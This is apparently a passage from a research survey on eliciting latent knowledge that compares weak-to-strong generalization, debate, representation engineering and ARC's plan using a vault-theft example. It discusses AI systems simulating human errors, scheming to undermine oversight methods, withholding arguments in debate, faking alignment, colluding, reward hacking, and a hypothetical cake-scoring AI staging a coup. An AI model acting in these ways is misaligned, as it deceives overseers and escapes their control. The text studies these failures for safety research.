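Suppose an unaided person labels all 1,000 vault scenes and gets 300 wrong, so her error is 0.3. If the reporter can express the direct translator but can't fully express her mistakes, the theorem guarantees an improvement. For instance, if the reporter's disagreement with her labels is 0.1, its error is at most 0.2. But a reporter that can express the human simulator will match every label, so the disagreement is zero and the theorem guarantees only that the reporter will do no worse than she did.

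One might try to prevent this by keeping the reporter very simple, for example by using a linear probe. This works only if the probe can't learn the human simulator, but Farquhar and colleagues found probes that predicted Alice's opinion of a movie review, which suggests that it may be able to. A restriction tight enough to exclude the simulator may also exclude the translator first, as can happen with a penalty on complexity. The second assumption would then fail, and disagreement with the labels could mean that the reporter had become worse.

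Charikar and colleagues conclude from the theorem that it may be worth looking for supervisors whose labels are hard for the student to fit. Citing the ELK report, they suggest that such supervisors are the best at eliciting what a strong model already knows. People may be close to the worst supervisors by this measure, because their judgments may be so easy for models to imitate.

The theorem also assumes that the student is used on the same mix of questions it was trained on. In ELK's starting setup, the supervisor makes no errors on the easy scenes, so the student can't improve on it there, and the theorem doesn't cover the other scenes.

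### Mistakes surrounded by correct answers

A student that can copy a mistake may still avoid it if copying would make it wrong elsewhere. *Theoretical Analysis of Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (Lang, Sontag and Vijayaraghavan, 2024) studies this with a supervisor that mislabels some examples and skips others. The supervisor is a crude rule that labels a movie review positive if "incredible" appears more often than "horrible", negative if "horrible" appears more often, and otherwise gives no label.

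Suppose the rule wrongly labels a review positive when it calls a film "an incredible waste of time", but correctly labels a paraphrase that calls the film "a horrible waste of time". A student that treats paraphrases alike can't fit both labels. If mislabelled reviews have many correctly labelled paraphrases, training will penalize such a student for copying the rule's mistakes, because it will get the paraphrases wrong too.

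Lang and colleagues measure these connections with a number c. If c is 1, any sizeable group containing, say, 30% of the correctly labelled reviews has paraphrases among at least 30% of the mislabelled ones. If c is 0.5, the guaranteed share is half as large. Let α be the share of reviews that the supervisor mislabels, out of those with a given true label. For a student that always treats paraphrases alike, and under some further conditions, the bound is

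student's error ≤ disagreement + α(1 − 1.5c).

With α at 20%, c at 0.8 and a disagreement of 20%, the student's error is at most 16%, which is lower than the supervisor's. If c were only 0.5, the bound would be 25%, which would not guarantee any improvement. Unlike in the earlier theorem, more disagreement raises the bound on the student's error. But a student that treats paraphrases alike can't agree too closely with the faulty labels.

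The test used a linear classifier on top of SentenceBERT, a model that turns sentences into lists of numbers. The table gives the student's worst result in five runs.

| True label | Estimated c | Rule's error | Student's error on reviews the rule labels | Student's error on reviews it skips |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Negative | 0.85 | 11% | 4% | 16% |
| Positive | 0.50 | 33% | 35% | 29% |

The student corrected most of the rule's mistakes on negative reviews but made no net correction on positive ones, as a tighter version of the bound had suggested. On reviews containing neither "incredible" nor "horrible", which the rule skips, it did much better than guessing. A student that only counts words could have put all its weight on those two words. It would then have reproduced the rule perfectly, making it the human simulator in this example, and would have been useless on the reviews the rule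 skips.

People also skip the unclear cases in ELK's starting setup, so this theory matches the vault example more closely than the first one does. But its bound requires the supervisor to be wrong on fewer than half of the examples with each true label. An unaided person who misses 300 of the vault's 400 thefts is wrong on 75% of them, so the bound doesn't apply.

It is harder to decide which scenes count as neighbours, the vault's equivalent of paraphrases. If neighbours are scenes with similar footage, a hidden theft is a neighbour of a scene where the diamond is safe, and the human simulator treats the two alike. A hidden theft may instead be a neighbour of an obvious one if neighbours are scenes that the predictor represents in similar ways, and the direct translator treats those neighbours alike. The theorem allows either definition, but it doesn't guarantee that training will follow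 the second. Some thefts may have no correctly labelled neighbours under any useful definition, because they rely on a trick unlike any that people have caught.

### Random mistakes and systematic ones

Burns and colleagues also asked whether two equally accurate supervisors could have different effects if one made random errors and the other made correlated ones. Somerstep, Maia Polo and colleagues (2025), in *A Transfer Learning Framework for Weak to Strong Generalization*, show that in theory they can. They assume a strong model can already respond in several ways, which they call latent concepts, and that the supervisor demonstrates the right concept badly. In their main example, the concept is talking like a pirate. They asked Falcon 7B, a small language model, to say in pirate style who played Billy the Kid in the film *The Left Handed Gun*. It named John Wayne instead of Paul Newman.

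If the supervisor's mistakes are random noise, they cancel out over enough examples, and the student is right on average. It just needs more labels than it would if they were clean. Systematic mistakes don't cancel. Developers can hold the student back, for instance by training it only briefly so that it stays close to the original model. Let η be the strength of this pull. Somerstep and colleagues prove, for a simplified linear model, that the student's expected squared error is at least

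(1/(1 + η))² · W + (η/(1 + η))² · S,

where W is the squared bias of the supervisor and S is that of the original strong model, which hasn't learned the new concept. With η at 1, the student keeps a quarter of each. A stronger pull removes more of the supervisor's mistakes, but it also removes more of what the supervisor was supposed to teach.

An alternative is to have the strong model rewrite the labels. Some of the supervisor's answers go into the strong model's prompt as examples, the model answers new questions, and it is then trained on its own answers. In one case, GPT-3.5 picked up the pirate style from the examples and correctly named Paul Newman. In a simplified mathematical model, the chance that the strong model infers the wrong concept falls exponentially with the number of examples, though more slowly when the supervisor is worse.

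The next table shows how GPT-4o-mini did on questions about common misconceptions after learning from Llama 2 7B. Another model scored its answers for accuracy and pirate style, each from 1 to 10.

| Method | Accuracy | Style |
|---|---|---|
| Strong model rewrites the labels | 7.33 | 7.99 |
| Training through a model of intermediate strength | 3.79 | 8.42 |
| Stand-in for the confidence loss | 7.92 | 2.38 |

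The last row is only a rough test of the confidence loss. Somerstep and colleagues couldn't change how OpenAI's models calculate their loss, so they trained on two answers to each question, one from the supervisor and one from the strong model.

In a more practical test, on mathematics, training GPT-3.5 directly on weak models' solutions often left it much worse than before, while training it on the rewritten solutions improved it. The rewritten solutions helped GPT-4o-mini only a little. Somerstep and colleagues argue that weak-to-strong generalization has happened only if the student beats the same strong model without any weak supervision.

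The theory assumes that the supervisor's answers have nothing in common with any concept except the right one. The difficulty in ELK is that "what the supervisor would say" may be one of the concepts, and it matches her answers better than the truth does. Suppose the model's initial odds are 100 to 1 that the examples show the truth rather than her opinion, and that each mistake is ten times as likely if they show her opinion. Two mistakes make the odds even, and a third makes the model favour copying her. If the examples contain no mistakes, the odds stay at 100 to 1, so the outcome depends on the initial odds.

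### Finding a concept the student hasn't singled out

*The Mechanism of Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (Awano and Suzuki, 2026) considers a student that has partly located a concept but hasn't identified it. The inputs to the paper's small neural network have d dimensions, and each task depends on a single direction among them. Earlier training has narrowed the student's search to a smaller space of s dimensions that contains the right direction. The supervisor specializes in one task and has nearly found the direction for it.

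The student can provably find the direction from about s^(3/2) of the supervisor's outputs, however large d is. The supervisor needs roughly d^(p/2) · s^((p−2)/2) examples, where p measures how well hidden the signal is. With d at 10,000, s at 100 and p at 4, the student needs about 1,000 examples and the supervisor about 10 billion, ignoring constants and logarithms. This supports the idea that a little supervision can be enough when it only has to identify something the model has almost learned.

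However, the student is only guaranteed to be as accurate as its supervisor. Its proven advantage is that it keeps its other skills, whereas ordinary fine-tuning on the true task would make it forget tasks whose directions resemble the new one. Keeping those skills depends on special conditions, including that nearly all the training inputs come from the relevant small space. For ELK, the most doubtful assumption is that such a space exists, because in an ontology mismatch the predictor may have no compact region that contains "diamond".

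### Doing without the supervisor, or describing it

*Unsupervised Elicitation of Language Models* uses no supervisor, so the student has no supervisor's errors to copy. The method searches for a set of labels that don't contradict one another and that the model can each predict from the others. This is a broader version of the consistency check in contrast-consistent search, and it has a similar weakness. The search could return a viewer's beliefs about the vault instead of the truth, because a model that is good at predicting people could predict each of those beliefs from the rest. Canavan and colleagues' finding about political leaning suggests that this is a real risk for unsupervised methods.

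*Evaluation-Conditioned Training* keeps the flawed supervisors but adds a description of the judge, including its flaws, to each training prompt. When the model is used after training, the prompt describes an ideal judge instead. The argument is that models tend to learn simple patterns first, so they may skip a supervisor's complicated mistakes but will pick up simple ones, such as a liking for agreement. If the prompt accounts for the mistake, the model can learn it as a fact about that judge rather than as a rule for every answer.

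In one experiment, the model had to classify a user's answer to a one-digit addition as correct or incorrect. Rejecting a wrong answer earned a reward of 1. Accepting it earned between 0.5 and 1.5, depending on how suggestible the judge was, and the prompt described this suggestibility as a percentage from 33% to 100%. The researchers then tested the model with a judge of 0% suggestibility, a level not used in training. The table compares this model with one trained without the suggestibility descriptions and one trained with them shuffled.

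| Training | Wrong answers accepted | Overall accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| No description | 47.9% | 51.5% |
| Shuffled descriptions | 47.6% | 48.4% |
| Correct descriptions | 21.6% | 73.8% |

Six of the nine training runs with correct descriptions worked well, but in the other three the model never stopped agreeing with the user, a split that the averages don't show.

In the other experiment, researchers trained a model on politically slanted texts with labels ranging from "strong progressive" to "strong conservative". When prompted for an unbiased perspective, which no training label had described, the model gave even-handed answers in 64.8% of pairs, compared with 49.8% for a model trained without labels. The original model, before any slanted training, reached 82.0%, though it refused to answer more often, so the labels prevented only part of the decline. The researchers treat these numbers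 as rough because closely related models wrote the training texts and graded the answers.

For the vault, this would mean marking some labels as coming from an unaided person and others as coming from people with increasing AI help, then asking what a judge who knew everything would say. A perfect simulation of that judge would be as good as a direct translator. But neither experiment required the model to go beyond its best supervisor. In the arithmetic task, every judge below about 67% suggestibility already rewarded rejecting a wrong answer more than accepting it, so about half of the training favoured the right behaviour. In the political task, "unbiased" lies between the labels the model had seen. By contrast, for the last 100 vault scenes, every judge in training would reward the answer "still there", and the model would have to work out that a better judge wouldn't. The researchers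 also acknowledge that a model may disregard an implausible judge and use the description only as a clue to which real judge is grading it.

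## Can the programmes make up for one another's weaknesses?

None of the four programmes solves ELK alone yet, but a developer could use all of them on the same model. The combination would be much safer than any single programme only if they fail in different cases.

### Better labels and better generalization

*Combining weak-to-strong generalization with scalable oversight* (Leike, 2023) lists several ways to combine the two approaches. In one, people judge a set of debates, and the strongest available model learns from their verdicts to judge new debates. In another, people use AI help wherever it works and rely on generalization for the rest, such as tasks where checking an answer is no easier than producing it.

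In *Scalable oversight and weak to strong generalization*, Radhakrishnan and colleagues (2023) argue that the two approaches are one line of research, because scalable oversight strengthens the supervisor and weak-to-strong generalization changes what the model being trained learns from the supervisor. In one of their hybrids, a strong model learns to imitate a person who delegates subtasks to a weaker model. The researchers could add random errors to the labels, in the hope that the strong model learns something more robust than the answers the person and the weaker model would give together.

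In the vault example, better labels would make generalization easier. An unaided person misses too many thefts for the theorem about mislabelled movie reviews to apply. A person with AI help misses only 100 of the 400 thefts, which is few enough, though those 100 may still lack the correctly labelled neighbours the theorem needs. Random errors wouldn't help much. If they flipped a tenth of the labels, about ten of those 100 scenes would be labelled "gone", and the other 90 would still favour the simulator of an aided human.

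Leike guessed that such techniques could align models trained with up to 10,000 times as much computation as human-level ones. Simple weak-to-strong training might provide a factor of 10, and another factor of 10 to 100 might come from the fact that judging work is easier than doing it. Scalable oversight or other techniques would have to supply the remaining factor of 10 to 100. These factors multiply only if each technique still works on models too capable for the other techniques to align.

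At some point the model has to answer questions whose answers nobody can check, and developers then take what Leike calls a "leap of faith on generalization". He dislikes this because a superhuman model would probably know when developers were taking the leap and could choose that moment to turn on them. He thinks weak-to-strong training can still be useful as a check on a model that developers trained another way.

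Radhakrishnan and colleagues propose testing methods in two ways, depending on whether the model is assumed to be scheming. If it isn't scheming, researchers can hold back the correct answers in some field and see how close each method gets to them. If it is scheming, a red team (people who play the attacker) makes copies of the model that try to undermine the method, and the defenders have to use those copies. Radhakrishnan and colleagues found it unclear how anyone could become confident that weak-to-strong methods work on scheming models. A commenter expected some scalable oversight methods to pass the second test, but no weak-to-strong methods.

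### What happened when researchers combined them

Lang, Huang and Li (2025), in *Debate Helps Weak-to-Strong Generalization*, used Qwen-7B, a language model with seven billion parameters, to supervise Qwen-14B, which is twice as large. Their method has three steps:

1. Two copies of the strong model debate each question for three turns, defending opposite answers that they receive at random.
2. Four copies of the weak model train on correct labels for half of the data. Each copy reads a different debate about each question.
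3. The average of the four models' predictions labels the other half, and the strong model trains on those labels.

The table compares this with plain weak-to-strong training. The last column shows the performance gap recovered (PGR).

| Dataset | Weak supervisor | Student, plain | Student, with debate | Strong ceiling | PGR, plain and with debate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SciQ | 90.0% | 91.5% | 92.6% | 93.4% | 44% and 77% |
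| BoolQ | 86.0% | 88.0% | 88.7% | 89.9% | 51% and 69% |
| CosmosQA | 87.5% | 88.2% | 88.8% | 89.8% | 30% and 57% |
| AnthropicHH | 48.8% | 49.5% | 50.2% | 50.8% | 35% and 70% |

The gains in PGR look large because the gaps are small. On SciQ, a set of science questions, debate raised accuracy by only 1.1 percentage points. On AnthropicHH, where the model predicts which of two chatbot replies people preferred, even the ceiling was about as accurate as guessing, so closing 70% of that gap means very little.

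Most of the improvement came from using several debates. With a single weak model that read one debate per question, the student gained at most 0.2 points over plain training. Four weak models that all read the same debate added at most another 0.2. Lang, Huang and Li conclude that the improvement depends mainly on variety among the debates. That seems right, but averaging over varied inputs often improves predictions even without debate. Debate also did better than consultancy with randomly assigned answers, though they point out that this is a weak baseline. Extending the debates beyond three turns didn't help, because the debaters lost track of long transcripts.

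Others have tried related designs. In *Improving Weak-to-Strong Generalization with Scalable Oversight and Ensemble Learning* (2024), the weak model judged the debaters' final explanations, and its verdicts were used as labels. In *Strong Empowered and Aligned Weak Mastered Annotation for Weak-to-Strong Generalization*, Li et al. (2025) had the strong model write a simple decision tree for each example, and the weak model picked out the informative parts. They report that this worked on six preference datasets.

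*Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal, 2026) tests more directly whether debate helps a weak judge produce better labels for training a strong model. A critic agreed or disagreed with a stronger model's answer, and a weaker judge then ruled on the answer. Debate raised the judge's score by 7 to 16 percentage points over consultancy on three of five pairs of models and made no difference on the other two. It helped when the critic was better than the judge at spotting wrong answers and the judge checked the critic's claims instead of just summarizing them. Judges mostly stopped approving wrong answers, which matters for training because approving them rewards a model for flawed work.

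Almost all of the benefit came from the critic's first statement, and further rebuttals added nothing measurable. *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF* (2026) found that rebuttals could help in training with a weakened AI judge. The researchers switched off the judge's step-by-step reasoning and limited its visible answer to fewer than 50 words. Its verdicts then remained most reliable when the first debater could reply to the second, and least reliable when there was no second debater. In preliminary runs with the normal judge, the extra reply gave no advantage.

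This is encouraging for tasks like code, where a critic can name an input that makes a program fail and the judge can check it. The last 100 vault scenes contain nothing comparable that a judge could check within the budget.

### Debate with evidence from inside a model

In these experiments, the judge learns what a model represents only if a debater tells her. Debaters could also cite evidence from a model's activations if they had the access that Irving and colleagues considered giving them in 2018. Dung and Mai (2025), in *AI Alignment Strategies from a Risk Perspective*, suggest training a model with debate and then applying representation engineering. This technique finds directions in a model's activations associated with a concept such as honesty, and strengthens or weakens them to change the model's behaviour.

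Suppose Bob says that the diamond is gone in one of the last 100 scenes, and cites the output of a probe on the predictor's activations as evidence. The judge can't follow the theft, but she can check the probe's accuracy on the 900 scenes that people labelled correctly with AI help. If it was right every time, Bob might win a debate that he would lose on argument alone. Debate could also help interpretability, because debaters could examine far more of a network than people can and point out where an interpretation is wrong.

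Alice can cite a probe too. Hers indicates that the diamond is there, and it was also right on all 900 scenes, because it tracks what an aided person would conclude. The judge could treat the disagreement as a warning and reject the plan, which would be an improvement over ordinary debate. But if Bob can search through thousands of probes, he may find one that fits the 900 scenes and raises a false alarm about a good plan. The judge needs a reason to trust one probe over another, which ELK's regularizers were supposed to provide.

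Training could also change the internals that these methods read. Dung and Mai worry that combining representation engineering with training may teach models to deceive more effectively. One precaution would be to keep the predictor fixed while the debaters train. Radhakrishnan and colleagues note that any method that reads internals is difficult to test. To attack the method, a red team must be able to reshape the model's internals, but a real scheming model probably couldn't reshape its own, so the test would make the method look weaker than it is.

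### ARC's plan and the cakes

Christiano and colleagues see ELK as one part of a larger plan, which they explain with a deliberately silly example. Suppose the most efficient way to train very intelligent AI turned out to be having it make cakes and scoring each one from 1 to 10 for deliciousness. An AI called Cakey, trained this way, might eventually stage a coup and force people to give all its cakes a 10 for the rest of time. The plan tries to obtain Cakey's knowledge without training Cakey:

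1. Use imitative generalization and amplification to search for instructions that would let a person with AI help make cakes as delicious as Cakey's.
2. The best instructions may be opaque, such as "run this physics simulation". Use ELK to translate the model of the world they contain into things people care about, such as whether people are alive.
3. Have the aided person use that model and the translation to score predicted futures.
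4. Train a reward model on these scores, and use it to train a new AI.

The search in the first step replaces Cakey's training. It adjusts the instructions until people who follow them do as well as Cakey would have, so the knowledge ends up in the instructions instead of in a system trained to get high scores for cakes.

For the third step, Christiano and colleagues suggest that a person look only about a day ahead and decide whom she would trust with later decisions. This avoids asking her to judge the distant future, which ELK can't help with if it only answers plain factual questions. She might compare the person she would be tomorrow if the AI locks the door with the person she would be if it doesn't. Whoever she picks then picks someone else, and so on, until somebody knows enough to judge the long-term consequences. Each time, ELK has to confirm that the people involved are safe and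 are what they appear to be.

They describe this as a rough illustration. A long chain of handovers needs each handover to be very reliable. If each one succeeds 99.9% of the time and failures are independent, the chance that 1,000 in a row succeed is only about 37%.

After looking for hard cases in every step, Christiano and colleagues believed that much of the difficulty was in the second. The other steps still need to work. People must be able to use the instructions, and the search must not take too much compute. Even if the scores are perfect, the fourth step could produce an AI that behaves well in training and seeks power once deployed. Christiano and colleagues expect work on ELK to also help with this, because both problems require a regularizer that favors an honest solution over a dishonest one with the same training loss.

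The parts of the plan might also work better together. Even if a penalty on computation does not produce an honest reporter, it could make translation a useful shortcut, so that a dishonest reporter contains a direct translator. Imitative generalization might then be able to extract that translator.

### A safety case built on debate

A safety case is a structured argument that a system is unlikely to do significant harm in the setting where its developers want to use it. *An alignment safety case sketch based on debate* (2025) splits a claim about a system's safety into smaller claims, explains why these would be enough, and addresses "defeaters", which are reasons the argument might fail. The sketch concludes that the argument "is not strong with current techniques", but it became the basis for the alignment part of the UK AI Security Institute's research agenda.

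As Elasky and colleagues summarize the argument, debate training is supposed to help produce honest systems. This requires a reward signal that developers can trust and assumptions about convergence, exploration and obfuscated arguments. Convergence matters because a proof that honesty wins at equilibrium doesn't apply to debaters whose training didn't reach that equilibrium. Exploration matters because training can reward only the arguments that debaters try. If no debater mentions that the plan corrupts the camera's memory, none can learn that mentioning it wins. A scheming model might avoid the subject on purpose. Biases that all the judges share are a further problem.

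Other programmes could support some of these assumptions. To tell whether a debater is holding back an argument, researchers would want to know whether it represents the argument internally, which is an ELK problem. Weak-to-strong training may help with a judge's random mistakes, but not with shared biases. Elasky and colleagues tested only one prerequisite, which is whether debate makes a weak judge more accurate on tasks with checkable answers.

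*Clear, Compelling Arguments* (2026) criticizes work on alignment safety cases more generally, because much of it tries to justify a system after developers have built it. Older safety-critical industries instead use safety cases to find and reduce hazards throughout a system's life. For debate, that would mean looking for ways judges could be fooled before choosing how to train the debaters, and continuing the search after deployment.

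### Do the methods fail in the same cases?

Suppose two checks each miss 10% of thefts. Out of 1,000 thefts, the first misses 100. If the second check's mistakes are independent of the first's, it catches 90 of those and misses 10, so together they miss 1%. If both miss the same 100, together they still miss 10%. In between, the share that both miss is

p² + r · p(1 − p),

where p is each check's miss rate and r is the correlation between their misses. With p at 10% and r at 0.5, it is 5.5%, so even a moderate correlation removes half of the benefit.

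Dung and Mai tried to find out which alignment techniques are likely to fail together. They chose seven techniques and seven general conditions under which a technique might fail, then used the existing literature to judge whether each condition would affect each technique. The table gives their verdicts for the four techniques closest to the programmes compared here.

| Could this make the technique fail? | Weak-to-strong | Debate | Representation engineering | Amplification |
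|---|---|---|---|---|
| Developers won't pay much extra for safety | no | unclear | no | yes |
| AI becomes extremely capable, or improves in sudden jumps | yes | yes | no | no |
| Models start pretending to be aligned early in training | yes | no | yes | no |
| AI systems collude | yes | yes | no | no |
| Narrow training on bad behaviour makes a model bad more widely | yes | yes | no | no |
| Judging a task isn't much easier than doing it | yes | yes | no | no |
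| Good behaviour in training generalizes dangerously | yes | yes | yes | yes |

Weak-to-strong training shares nearly all its weaknesses with training on human or AI ratings, partly because developers apply all three to an already pretrained model in much the same way. Amplification has fewer weaknesses but costs far more, and so does "Scientist AI", a proposed system that explains and predicts without pursuing goals. Dung and Mai put debate and representation engineering in a third group, whose costs are moderate and whose weaknesses mostly don't overlap. They recommend research on combining the two.

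The exception is the last row, where neither technique is safe. That row would include a human simulator, so it is the closest to ELK's problem. Debate also gets a generous verdict on models that pretend to be aligned. The verdict relies on formal results in which honest strategies succeed, but the dishonest answer wins in the last 100 vault scenes. For amplification, Dung and Mai warn in their text of deception and collusion among the assistants, although their table lists it as suffering from neither.

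They call their analysis exploratory and highly uncertain, and its yes-or-no entries don't show how often two methods fail on the same question. Two methods that both struggle with very capable AI might still miss different thefts. Methods with quite different entries might also miss the same ones. For example, debate and a probe would do so if the probe had learned from people who relied on debate.

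The available measurements suggest that failures do overlap. In their post on when debate helps a weak judge, Elasky and colleagues report that, for one pair of models, the judge's recall (the share of relevant cases it identified) was 88% when the critic was right and 47% when the critic was wrong. If the judge's and critic's mistakes were independent, the two figures would be about the same. The overlap may arise because some questions are hard for both, but the judge is still least useful as a second check when the critic is wrong, which is when a check is most needed.

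Leike hopes that many checks would leave only two possibilities, a truthful model or an "incredibly consistent liar", and that enough checks would make such consistent lying too hard for the best models. His checks include interpretability, cross-examination, and comparing a model's answer to a whole task with its answers to the parts. This is a good reason to use many checks against a model that invents lies. But a model that simulates an aided human doesn't have to invent anything, because it repeats the beliefs of someone who is already fairly consistent. Of these three checks, interpretability has the best chance of exposing such a model, if researchers can tell the human's beliefs from the predictor's.

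Even a combined miss rate of 1% is less reassuring because the SmartVault searches through many possible actions. If it considers 10,000 different thefts that look good on camera, about 100 will get past two independent checks, and one is enough for a theft to go undetected. Researchers could stage their own thefts and count how many get past both checks. That would show how much the checks' failures overlap on tricks people can think of, but the overlap could be much larger on other tricks, because both checks learned from people who couldn't label those.
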